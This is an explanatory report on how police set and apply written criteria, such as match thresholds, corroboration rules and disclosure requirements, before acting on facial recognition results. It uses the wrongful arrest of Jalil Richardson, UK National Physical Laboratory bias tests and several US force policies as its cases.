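# Written evaluation criteria for AI outputs in arrests and other high-stakes decisions

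## From an AI output to an arrest: where written criteria apply

Written criteria for AI outputs are rules about what an output must satisfy, or what must accompany it, before anyone acts on it. An AI output is whatever the system gives the decision-maker, such as a candidate from a face search, a risk score for a defendant, an alert about a message, or a passage of text. Police forces, courts and child protection agencies all have to judge when an output is good enough to act on, and written criteria settle part of that judgement before a case arises. In police facial recognition, software compares a picture of an unknown person with stored photographs of known people, and police may then decide to make an arrest.

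One such arrest was of Jalil Richardson, a father of ten from Charlotte, North Carolina. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* recounts that in April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from a stranger in a grocery store parking lot and later learned that it was stolen. An investigator at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched for the seller's face with facial recognition software, which returned Richardson, who lived 400 miles away, as an "85 percent match". According to the office's statement in Action News Jax's *JSO*, a local television report, officers then showed a photo line-up separately to the buyer and to his brother, who had been at the sale, and both picked Richardson. A judge signed a warrant, and police arrested him in March 2026.

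Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville. At a hearing where he had a lawyer, the buyer identified him again and a second judge found the evidence sufficient. Prosecutors filed charges, then dropped them in May 2026, after his lawyer produced timesheets showing he was at work in North Carolina at the time of the sale. By then he had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

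The 85 percent was a similarity score, which measures how alike two face images are according to one algorithm. The software reduces each face to a numerical code, called a template, and the score expresses how close two templates are. Some systems print it as a percentage and others on a scale from zero to 1,000, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). The ACLU filed the complaint for Robert Dillon, whom police wrongly arrested after a search by the same sheriff's office. No court has yet tested its allegations, but its account of what a score measures is standard.

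So the figure did not mean there was an 85% chance that Richardson had sold the car. To work out that probability from the score, an investigator would need to know how often photographs of two different people reach 85 on that algorithm, with footage of that quality, and how many faces the software had searched. A search through millions of photographs will often turn up a good lookalike whether or not the culprit is among them. The sheriff's office told Action News Jax that the score is "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are", which confuses similarity with probability. The station had reported a match "with 85% accuracy", but accuracy is a property of a system over many searches, not of a single result.

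A higher similarity score does not solve the problem either. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* describes a sworn declaration by a former security guard at a Nevada casino, who said he received up to a dozen false alerts a day with similarity scores of 100 percent, some for people who looked nothing like the stored photograph. He said close to half of the alerts were false, while the casino's security director said about 10 percent were.

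An 85 percent result could support only an investigative lead, meaning information that justifies further enquiry but not, by itself, an arrest. Sheriff T.K. Waters had taken that view of Dillon's case a year earlier, when he said he would probably throw out of his office any officer who offered a facial recognition hit as grounds for arrest. His office maintains that it had more than a hit in Richardson's case, but Richardson's wife told Action News Jax that an officer gave the 85 percent result as the reason for the charge.

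### The chain from image to arrest

Seven decisions lay between the parking-lot footage and the jail, and a written criterion could have governed any of them.

First, the investigator chooses which image to submit, and whoever operates the software decides whether it is fit to search with. A written criterion can set a minimum number of pixels between the eyes or exclude faces turned away from the camera. The ACLU cites guidance from the federal forensic standards body, OSAC, that current systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the centres of the eyes, and that the lower end suits only ideal conditions. The ACLU also alleges that the Jacksonville office had no written minimum for the searches it runs for other forces. In Richardson's case, court documents mention both the surveillance video and a fake Georgia identity card that the seller had handed over, whereas the sheriff's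 office mentions only the footage. A card photograph is usually sharper than a surveillance still, but a forged card may not show the face of the man who carried it.

Someone must then decide whether to search, and against which photographs. In retrospective facial recognition, police search a stored image against a database after an event; in live facial recognition, cameras scan passers-by against a watchlist. British forces run more than 25,000 retrospective searches a month on their national database of custody photographs, according to a UK government factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). The Jacksonville office has access to a Florida system called FACESNXT, which may or may not be the one that returned Richardson. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reports that FACESNXT holds about 15 million mugshots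 and 25 million driver's licence photographs and is open to 221 agencies. Criteria at this step can limit who may search and for what purpose. The Cocoa Beach Police Department, another Florida force, also uses FACESNXT. Its written procedure, *Biometric Identification Program* (2026), requires officers to finish online training before they get access and to enter a case number as the reason for each search.

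The match threshold is the similarity score below which the system returns no candidate or alert. The police choose it, according to the government's plain-language guide, also titled *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). A higher threshold flags fewer innocent people but misses more wanted ones. The usual measure of errors affecting innocent people is the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that still return at least one candidate. Some retrospective searches return dozens or even hundreds of candidates, at most one of whom is the person sought.

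A force can also set its own cut-off, separate from the one in the software, and require investigators to drop any candidate who scores below it. When Action News Jax asked the Jacksonville office what percentage it considers enough to pursue a lead, the office said it was working on an answer.

A person then compares the faces. In Britain, a specially trained operator examines the returned images, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms. After a live alert, an officer on the street compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. In Cocoa Beach, the officer who ran the search also decides whether there is a match, and consults a supervisor or a more experienced user "as needed". Written criteria could specify what training reviewers must have, how many must compare the faces, whether the second may see the first one's answer, and what wording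 they may use for their conclusions.

The investigator next chooses what other evidence to collect. Corroboration is evidence that links the person to the offence and does not derive from the AI output. There is serious doubt that the two line-ups in Jacksonville qualify, because the software had selected Richardson for his resemblance to the man in the images. The ACLU argues in Dillon's case that an innocent candidate found this way will look like the culprit, while police choose the other faces in the line-up for their likeness to the candidate, so a witness who honestly remembers the culprit will tend to pick the candidate. The ACLU counts only the buyer's line-up in Richardson's case, but on this argument a second one adds little. The sheriff's office answers that both witnesses had spent about 30 minutes with the seller. That is a fair point about their memory, but a witness with a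 good memory is still more likely to mistake the closest lookalike in a large database for the culprit than a random stranger. A written rule could have required other evidence, such as a sign that Richardson had been in Florida, which he says nobody checked.

An arrest must then meet a legal standard. In the United States that standard is probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed a crime. Reasonable suspicion is a lower standard that requires specific facts, not just a hunch, and permits only a brief stop. Under *Arrests*, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office's standing order for its deputies, a judge issues an arrest warrant on probable cause, and officers may detain a person on either standard. In England and Wales, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allows an officer to arrest on suspicion without a warrant, if there are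 reasonable grounds both for suspecting that the person is guilty of an offence and for believing the arrest necessary. The British factsheet applies a similar test to live alerts and leaves the officer on the spot to form the grounds.

Neither standard is a fixed percentage. The US Supreme Court held in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) that probable cause cannot be quantified in percentages because it depends on all the circumstances, and the 1984 Act attaches no number to reasonable grounds. An 85 percent score would therefore not settle whether either standard was met, even if it were a probability. The State Attorney's Office in Jacksonville nevertheless considered the 85 percent match and the two identifications together enough for probable cause.

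The last step is authorising the arrest. Supervisors, prosecutors and judges can all refuse, but they can consider only what the officer gives them. A criterion could require a supervisor to sign the warrant application, or require the officer to disclose the facial recognition search, the image quality and the other candidates' scores. The Independent Florida Alligator (2026) found that police in Gainesville, Florida, have no policy on when a report must mention facial recognition, so each officer decides.

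### Kinds of criteria

The criteria that a force can write for these steps come in several kinds:

- A numerical cut-off fixes a quantity, for instance a setting under which the software raises no alert for a similarity score below 0.64.
- A required-evidence rule fixes what must accompany the output. Detroit and the state of Indiana forbid an arrest that rests only on a facial recognition result followed by a photo line-up.
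- A procedural rule fixes who must look or sign. British safeguards require both a trained user and an investigating officer to examine every potential match from the national database.
- A fixed scale of conclusions limits what a reviewer may report. For fingerprint checks Cocoa Beach defines three responses: hit, no hit, and ambiguous, which covers a search with more than one possible match. For faces the same force asks its officers to record only that there was or was not a positive match, so a doubtful comparison has no category of its own.
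- A prohibition removes the output from the decision, or the technology from the force. The ACLU counts at least twenty jurisdictions that have banned police use of facial recognition, among them San Francisco, Boston and Vermont.

These rules would have had different effects in Richardson's case. A cut-off of 90 would have spared him, but it would also spare a guilty person who scored 85. Cocoa Beach forbids its officers to use a search result to establish probable cause. That rule would have removed the score from the evidence the State Attorney added together, but not the two identifications. The Detroit and Indiana rule directly addresses the weak point and would probably have stopped the warrant, unless the sheriff's office's undescribed "other evidence" independently tied him to the sale. Requiring one more signature might have changed nothing, since two judges and the prosecutors had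 the case before them and let it proceed.

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule fixes the answer in advance, for example by barring alerts below 0.64. A standard, such as "reasonable grounds", names a quality that someone must judge in each case. Cocoa Beach uses both. Its ban on using a search result for probable cause is a rule, while its demand that any action rest on "the officer's own identity determination" is a loose standard. The Jacksonville Beach police, who arrested Dillon, had almost the same wording in their order, and the ACLU argues that an officer could believe a line-up built around the search result satisfies it.

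Ad hoc judgement is even looser than a standard. It means deciding each case by considerations chosen at the time, with no stated test to bind the next case. Gainesville's practice on disclosure is an example. A standard at least requires every reviewer to answer the same question, and a court can examine the answer afterwards.

### What the criteria are for

A police force may write criteria to make its decisions consistent, accurate or accountable. Decisions are consistent if the same material leads to the same decision whoever reviews it. Researchers measure this by how often reviewers agree, called inter-rater agreement, and often correct it for chance with a statistic called Cohen's kappa. Decisions are accurate if the force arrests the right person and leaves others alone. They are accountable if there is a record from which an outsider can tell what test applied, whether the evidence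 met it and who decided.

A criterion can achieve one of these without the others. If Jacksonville had a rule that sent every candidate at 85 or above to a line-up, and every identified candidate to a judge, it would treat like cases alike and still arrest Richardson every time. A gifted examiner who works by eye may be right more often than any rule but leave nothing for a defence lawyer to check. Richardson's case was fairly well documented, with two line-ups, a warrant and a contested hearing, yet he spent 86 days in jail. Evidence that a criterion makes reviewers agree more often therefore doesn't show that it makes them more accurate.

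None of the parties to the Florida disputes defends an arrest based on a score alone, but they disagree about what should restrain officers. The sheriff's office calls the software "one tool in a large toolbox" and leaves investigators, prosecutors and judges to decide how much weight to give it in light of the whole case. The ACLU has asked a federal court to order written policies on the use of facial recognition and corresponding training. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, considers the technology too dangerous for police to use at all. A police force that accepts the need for written criteria still has to decide how binding they should be, for example whether an officer with a high score and two confident witnesses may make an arrest that the criteria prohibit.

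## How a match threshold is set and what it trades away

A match threshold is the simplest written criterion a police force can adopt, a single number that the software applies to every search. Choosing the number is harder because at almost any setting the software will return some innocent lookalikes or discard some correct matches, and moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other.

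### Why the two kinds of error trade off

To test a face-matching algorithm, a laboratory has it score the similarity of pairs of photographs, some of the same person and some of different people. Same-person scores vary because lighting, pose, expression and age differ between photographs. Different-person scores vary because some strangers look more alike than others. The two ranges usually overlap, because a poor photograph of the right person can score lower than a good photograph of a lookalike, so no threshold can separate them without error. A threshold within the overlap accepts some lookalikes and rejects some correct matches. Raising it rejects more lookalikes but also more correct matches, and lowering it does the reverse.

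The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives figures for this trade-off. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the algorithm that British police forces use for retrospective searches of the Police National Database, which holds custody photographs from forces across the country. The German company Cognitec makes the algorithm. The testers photographed 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. The database included a photograph of the person in 3,513 searches and lacked one in 3,914.

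| Threshold | Right person returned, when in the database | False candidate returned, when the person is absent: everyone | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

As the threshold falls, each additional correct match comes with more false candidates. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds the right person in 5.5 more searches per hundred and adds a false candidate to 0.2 per hundred. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 finds the right person in only 0.3 more searches per hundred and adds a false candidate to 19.5 per hundred.

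These photographs were good, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. A blurred still from a shop camera will tend to score lower against the right person, so a real search at 0.90 would probably miss more than 8% of the people it should find. The laboratory warns that a force may need to adjust the threshold to suit the quality of its images. The volunteers included a pair of identical twins. The software never mistook one for the other, because each twin's own photograph scored higher, but their scores against each other were in the normal range for two photographs of the same person. If only one twin had been in the database, a search for the other could have returned that twin as a match at an ordinary threshold.

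A better algorithm can ease the trade-off by widening the gap between same-person and different-person scores. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, plans to replace Cognitec's algorithm with one from the French company Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), same-person scores ran from 3,981 to 18,922 on the same set of photographs, and no different-person score exceeded 3,051. Any threshold in the gap, such as 3,500, gave no errors of either kind. The gap is unlikely to last in police use, because poor images will lower some same-person scores and a larger database will contain closer lookalikes.

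### Small error rates and large databases

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test, and a search compares the submitted image with all of them. The average number of false candidates is the number of images multiplied by the false match rate, the chance that a single comparison between images of two different people scores above the threshold.

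Suppose the false match rate is one in a million. Then:

19,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 19 false candidates per search

If a higher threshold cuts the rate to one in 100 million:

19,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 0.19 false candidates per search

That is about one false candidate in every five searches. If the errors are independent, the false positive identification rate is nearly 100% in the first case and about 17% in the second. An error rate of one in a million is strict for unlocking a phone, but in a search of this size it produces many lookalikes.

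The laboratory's results can be scaled up in the same way as those two illustrative rates. At a threshold of 0.80, the Cognitec algorithm returned a false candidate in 2.7% of searches through 180,000 photographs. If errors grew in proportion to the database, it would return about three false candidates in every search of 19 million. The true figure is probably lower, because the laboratory's database had equal numbers of women and men, and of Asian, Black and white people, whereas most people arrested in England and Wales are white men, for whom the algorithm made the fewest false matches. Even so, a force that takes 2.7% as its own error rate will underestimate how many false candidates it gets.

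### Errors per face and errors per alert

An error rate also depends on what the police divide by. Western Australia's police tried out live facial recognition between 22 June and 31 October 2026. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article written during the trial, cites police updates that counted more than 905,000 faces, 209 alerts and eight incorrect alerts. The force published an error rate of 0.0009%, which is the number of incorrect alerts divided by the number of faces. Dividing by the number of alerts instead gives 3.8%.

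The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports a final count of 1,380,882 faces, 292 alerts and nine incorrect alerts. The force again divides the incorrect alerts by faces, which gives 0.00065%. That figure is useful to a passer-by who wonders how likely the cameras are to flag her by mistake. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know what share of alerts pointed to the wrong person, which was 3.1%, or about one in 32.

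The share of alerts that are false depends heavily on how many listed people walk past. London's Metropolitan Police had ten false alerts out of 2,077 in 2024–25, according to POST, the UK Parliament's office of science and technology. That is 0.5% of alerts and 0.0003% of faces. London's error rate was about half of Western Australia's per face but less than a sixth per alert, because listed people also passed the London cameras about three times as often. Two forces with the same algorithm and threshold could therefore publish different error rates per alert because they chose different streets.

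Neither percentage covers the people on the watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert. Nobody can count them in ordinary use, so a high threshold will always look good if a police force reports only its false alerts.

### From the costs of error to a cut-off

A force can choose between the two errors deliberately if it is willing to say how bad each one is. Decision theory supplies the rule. Let p be the probability that the candidate is the person sought, given everything the police know. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, meaning action against the wrong person, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, meaning a failure to act against the right one. If the police act, they are wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If they do nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when

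(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose the police consider it nine times as bad to arrest an innocent person as to leave a guilty one at large. The cut-off is then 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, so they should arrest someone only if they are more than 90% sure that person is guilty. Only the ratio matters, so nobody needs to put a monetary value on either error. The rule assumes that correct decisions do no harm and that someone can weigh the two errors on one scale. People will disagree about the ratio, and it should differ between offences such as a car theft and a series of rapes.

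The cut-off also varies with the action. A few minutes spent checking where a candidate lives harms an innocent person much less than a night in a cell. A force might reasonably treat a missed lead as nine times worse than a wasted enquiry, which makes the cut-off for that check 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. A candidate can meet that cut-off and still fall far below the one for arrest.

A threshold can also be chosen from test results by weighing how bad each kind of error is. At 0.85, based on the figures for everyone in the table above, the software misses 26 people in 1,000 searches for people who are in the database and returns a false candidate in two of 1,000 searches for people who are not. If a false candidate is nine times as bad as a miss, the weighted total is 26 + (9 × 2), or 44. The total is 81 at 0.90 and 253 at 0.80, and 0.85 is the best of the five settings. If a miss is nine times as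 bad as a false candidate, 0.80 is best. The test results are the same in both cases, so the best threshold depends on how the errors are weighted. Anyone who sets a threshold takes a position on that weighting, even if they don't write it down.

A similarity score is not a probability, so an "85 percent match" should not be used as p and compared with the 0.9 needed for an arrest. The same score can correspond to very different probabilities depending on the size of the database alone. Suppose there is an even chance that the culprit is in a database of 19 million images, the threshold lets through 99% of correct matches, and the false match rate is one in a million. The software will return an average of 0.495 correct candidates and 19 false ones per search, so only about 2.5% of candidates will be the right person. If the same software searches 19,000 images at the same threshold, again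 with an even chance that the culprit is among them, it will return an average of 0.019 false candidates per search, and about 96% of candidates will be the right person.

Calibration estimates how likely a candidate with a given score is to be the person sought. A force would collect past searches in which it knows the true answer, group the candidates by score, and count how many in each band were the person sought. If 40% of those who scored between 84 and 86 were, p for a new candidate in that band would start at about 0.4. That figure would apply only to the algorithm, database and kind of image used, so the force would have to recalibrate after changing any of them. It would also have to establish the true answers independently of the match, since otherwise a conviction based on a mistaken identification would count as a success. Other evidence then raises or lowers p. Timesheets like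 Jalil Richardson's should lower it sharply, even though the score stays at 85.

### Why one threshold gives groups different error rates

A threshold of 0.80 can affect groups differently because their scores are not distributed in the same way. In the Cognitec test, pairs of photographs showing two different Black women tended to score higher than pairs showing two different white women, so more of them passed the threshold as false matches. Researchers often blame training photographs that under-represent some groups, which leave an algorithm worse at telling members of those groups apart. The laboratory measured the differences but did not test that explanation.

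At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. It was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. Among Black people, the rate was 9.9% for women but only 0.4% for men, a difference that averages by race or sex alone don't show. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 or over (0.1%).

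The journalists Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at some settings. This matches the laboratory's rates of 9.9% and 0.1%, but the true ratio could be far from 100. The test included only 60 Black women, which gave their rate a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, and the standard error for white women was as large as the 0.1% rate itself. Still, chance is a poor explanation for a gap this large.

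In a retrospective search, the person at risk from a false match is someone in the database who resembles the culprit. The laboratory therefore also worked out who would be the top false candidate if the police searched for people in proportion to arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women were 9% of these candidates but only about 1% of the arrests it used. Asian men were 27% of the candidates and 7% of the arrests, while white men were 29% of the candidates and 69% of the arrests. These shares are not a forecast, because the real database has a different mix of faces from the laboratory's evenly balanced one, but they show how much of the risk a single national threshold can shift from one group to others.

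Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false candidate in the test, so false positives no longer differed between groups. But a difference appeared in the misses, with the software finding 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. That inequality is easier to accept in a retrospective search, because a miss harms the victim of the crime and anyone the culprit goes on to hurt, rather than the person in the photograph.

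A force could instead equalise false positives by setting a separate threshold for each group. Someone would then have to classify every face by ethnicity and sex before searching, and the police would be openly applying different tests to people of different races. A more accurate algorithm avoids the problem as long as there is a gap between its scores for matching and non-matching faces. If the threshold is set below that gap, differences between groups begin to reappear. At a threshold of 2,010, Idemia's algorithm returned false candidates in 9.1% of searches for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although with so few volunteers the differences between ethnic groups at that setting were not statistically significant.

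### The Police National Database reversal

British police chiefs learned about the bias in the Cognitec algorithm in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey traced what happened next using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces nationally. The council ordered a higher threshold, which considerably reduced the differences between groups but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads, and the council reversed its decision.

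The higher threshold lasted a matter of weeks, but accounts of the timing differ. Wilding and Boffey date the warning to September 2024 and the reversal to "the following month", which could mean October. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, drawing on the police inspectorate's 2026 report, reports that the council informed chief constables of the new threshold in November 2024 and lowered it again later that month. Both accounts are consistent with a November reversal if September is the date of the warning alone and the council ordered the change in October.

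Forces said the change had turned "a once effective tactic" into one that "returned results of limited benefit". POST counts 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024, or about 21,000 a month. At that rate, searches returning a potential match would have dropped from about 11,800 a month to 2,900.

The published figures don't show how many of the lost candidates were the right person. In the laboratory's test, even a move from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only seven correct matches in every hundred, whereas the forces lost three quarters of their results. Most of the candidates who disappeared may have been lookalikes, in which case the police lost little except the work of checking them. Or images from real investigations may be so much poorer than the laboratory's that the new threshold discarded many correct matches too. Biometric Update reports a reduction in both. To find the proportions, the council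 would have needed to count the candidates confirmed by later evidence, both before and after the change. The forces complained about the number of leads, which includes leads to the wrong person.

The forces still had a reasonable argument for a low threshold. If the operator and the investigating officer who check each potential match reliably reject lookalikes, a false candidate takes only a few minutes to rule out, while a missed one may leave a violent man unidentified. In that case a low threshold is correct. But the reviewers' task is unusually hard, because the software picks out the most similar faces from 19 million images. The argument also assumes that false candidates burden only the police, when they also burden people in the database, some groups more than others.

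Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights, and one a court was unlikely to accept. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though nobody knows how many people the police questioned by mistake. POST has since linked the technology to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

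The Home Office published the laboratory's results in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the week before. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO said it was disappointed that nobody had told it sooner, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Home Office replied that the manual checks had always been in place, that police had reissued their training and guidance, and that it had bought a new algorithm.

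The Home Office's Cognitec software is outdated. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec's false match rate for its worst-affected group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% to 0.5% between releases in 2018 and 2024. An upgrade might have reduced the bias while losing fewer leads than the higher threshold did.

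The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the police use now. The Home Office does claim that the algorithm returns the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, that happens only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, which suggests the police use a threshold in the range where the differences between groups are large. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reported in August 2026 that the replacement was still planned, and that the Home Office and the council were relying on extra training and oversight in the meantime. In November 2026 the campaign group Big Brother Watch was still objecting to the use of the old algorithm "at biased settings".

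The next threshold will be set in much the same way. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025), on the Idemia test, promises recommended settings based on the laboratory's evidence and other sources, but leaves later changes to the police as a matter of operational policy. It does not commit the police to publishing the threshold or the reasons for changing it.

### How forces arrive at a number

Each developer uses its own scale, so a threshold can't be interpreted without the name and version of the algorithm. British forces use an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC for most live deployments. Its thresholds, like those of Cognitec's algorithm, fall between 0 and 1. The laboratory's 2023 test of the NEC system found one false positive at 0.62 and none at 0.64, according to the trade news site ID Tech Wire. At 0.70, Cognitec's algorithm returned false candidates in almost a third of searches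 for absent people. The tests differed in other ways, but a force that switched supplier and kept its old number would not know how strict its new setting was.

The 0.64 threshold that British forces use for live facial recognition comes from that 2023 test. At 0.58 and 0.56, false positives increased and fell disproportionately on Black people, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. The laboratory recommended 0.64 and the Home Office adopted it. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the Metropolitan Police moved from a minimum of 0.6 to 0.64 in July 2024, and that South Wales Police uses 0.64 and allows a lower setting only if the application gives "a full rationale". No law sets the threshold, and police can lower it without asking a judge.

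Of the numbers compared here, 0.64 has the clearest published reasoning. ID Tech Wire overstated the test result when it concluded that this setting eliminates the possibility of demographic bias altogether, because zero false positives in a laboratory test means only that the rate is low. A longer run of faces will eventually produce some, as London's ten false alerts show. POST attributes those alerts to a threshold of 0.6, but Eurasia Review dates the 962 arrests that came from the same alerts to the year ending September 2025, by which time the Metropolitan Police had been using 0.64 for over a year. All or most of the false alerts therefore came at 0.64.

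British forces also work to a national limit of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces, according to Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026). Under this very generous limit, Western Australia's cameras could have raised 1,380 false alerts, nearly five times as many alerts as they raised in total. The Home Office aimed for the same rate when it tried live facial recognition at the port of Holyhead in November 2025. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports that the trial covered about 7,500 faces at a threshold of 0.64 and produced no incorrect alerts. With so few faces, a system that made one false alert per 5,000 could easily have produced none.

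Essex Police uses an algorithm from another company, Corsight AI, with a threshold of 55. It commissioned two studies of possible bias. The National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant bias at 55, 60 or 65, but a Cambridge study was less favourable, and the force paused its deployments after receiving it. Expert findings can therefore differ even when a force has its own system tested at the threshold it uses. Western Australia's police disclose less, describing their threshold only as "conservative".

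Since July 2022, Virginia law has allowed local police to use a facial recognition algorithm only if it has shown at least 98% true positives on a relevant dataset in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with minimal variation between demographic groups. The 98% is a condition for approving a product. It does not require officers to discard a candidate who scores below 98, and a candidate from an approved product is not 98% likely to be the culprit. A high true positive rate is also weak evidence of accuracy by itself, because lowering the threshold can raise it. In the British test, Cognitec's algorithm found 99.8% of the people it should have found at a threshold of 0.70, but at that setting it also returned false candidates in a third of the searches that should have found no one. The Virginia statute sets no maximum for false positives, so its main protection for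 innocent people is the requirement on demographic variation.

In 2022, Delhi's police told the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, that they treat matches above 80% similarity as positive and those below 80% as false positives that need corroborating evidence. The foundation objected that the force had given no justification for the figure. A bigger problem is that, on the force's own description, a score above 80% seems to relieve the police of the need for other evidence. In Britain, a score above the threshold gives the police a candidate to check. Delhi's approach treats the score as though it were p, and the force has published no calibration to support doing so.

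US federal advice doesn't specify a match threshold. The *Biometric Technology Report* (December 2024), from the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Justice and the White House science office, lists best practices for police at every level of government. It recommends that every facial recognition system have a minimum similarity threshold, which may vary with the circumstances and which officers should override only in an emergency. It also recommends that agencies set a minimum image quality, train users to interpret similarity scores, and consider carefully whether to display the scores, since a high one may bias the reviewer. Leaving out a number was sensible, because no single threshold could suit every algorithm. But the report doesn't ask agencies to state what false positive rate they will accept, which they could compare across algorithms.

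The advice never bound state or local police. It has carried even less weight since January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that required the report. The Justice Department now keeps the report online as archived material that may be out of date. No federal statute requires police to set a match threshold.

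## What must be added to an AI match before an arrest

A match threshold determines only which candidates an investigator sees. American police policies commonly add that a match is an investigative lead and never the sole basis for an arrest. The word "sole" makes this rule easy to accept, but it also lets an officer comply with a match and almost anything else. How much the rule protects people depends on what the officer must add, who checks it, and whether the judge and the defence learn that software picked the suspect.

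### Four versions of the rule

The least detailed rule is in *Use of Facial Recognition*, a section of the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department manual. Officers may not use a potential match as the sole basis for an arrest, or for identifying a suspect, witness, victim or person of interest, but the section sets no test for the additional evidence. An officer who found that a candidate had once lived near the crime scene would have a second basis and could go ahead.

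New York's police have to do more. The NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), a policy revised that February, requires the investigator to establish probable cause "with other corroborating evidence" before an arrest. The policy does not define that phrase, and it also uses "corroborate" for a much weaker step, a background check "to corroborate a possible match". Such a check might show that the candidate has a criminal record, but the department searches only arrest and parole photographs, so even innocent candidates have been in trouble with the police before.

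The department also claims that it has never arrested anyone solely on the basis of facial recognition. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), the complaint that opened Robert Dillon's lawsuit, counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, including that of Trevis Williams in New York in April 2025. Both claims can be true because, according to the complaint, a witness or an officer visually identified the suspect after the match in every case it lists, so the match was never the sole basis for the arrest.

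The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center pools intelligence from several law enforcement agencies and runs face recognition searches for other forces. Under its *Face Recognition Policy* (2026), analysts compare the faces and check the candidate's background against the facts of the case before they pass on a lead. The policy treats the result as advisory and requires further investigation, but lets the force that requested the search decide what that investigation involves. The policy's main text does not forbid an arrest based only on a match and a photo line-up, although the ACLU lists Indiana with Detroit as forbidding it.

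Detroit's rule is the strictest of the four, and it resulted from a lawsuit. Software wrongly flagged Robert Williams's driving licence photograph as a likely match for a man filmed in 2018 at a Shinola watch shop, according to Insurance Journal's *Detroit to Pay $300K to Man Wrongfully Accused of Shoplifting* (2024). After a photo line-up, police arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. He alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the city had no policy on facial recognition when police used it in his case.

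The city settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and a set of new rules, which it may not weaken for four years. The terms are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), and the court can enforce them over the same period. Detroit's officers may not make an arrest or request a warrant based only on a match and a line-up identification. They also need "additional independent reliable evidence". Before the line-up, a supervisor must ensure that reliable evidence other than the match points to the suspect. A case like Williams's should now stop before the face search, since Detroit allows these searches only for violent crimes and first-degree home invasion, not for shoplifting.

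Under the settlement, the witness must also see one photograph at a time, shown by an officer who does not know which one shows the suspect. The line-up must include at least five other people, called fillers, whom officers choose to fit the witness's description of the offender. It may not include the photograph that the search returned. This last rule protects the suspect less than it seems to, because a different photograph of him still shows someone whom the software selected for his resemblance to the offender.

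The four policies differ just as much on who checks and who finds out:

| | Who checks the match | Who approves the arrest or warrant request | What the judge and the defence learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County | A qualified facial reviewer | Not specified | Not specified |
| Indiana | An analyst and, normally, a second one | Left to the force that asked | Left to the force that asked |
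| New York | The investigator who ran the search, colleagues and a supervisor | The assigned investigator judges probable cause | Prosecutors receive the information and disclose it to the defence; no rule on telling the judge |
| Detroit | Two examiners and a supervisor | Two commanding officers, in writing | Officers attach the lead report to the warrant request, and give it to prosecutors if there are charges |

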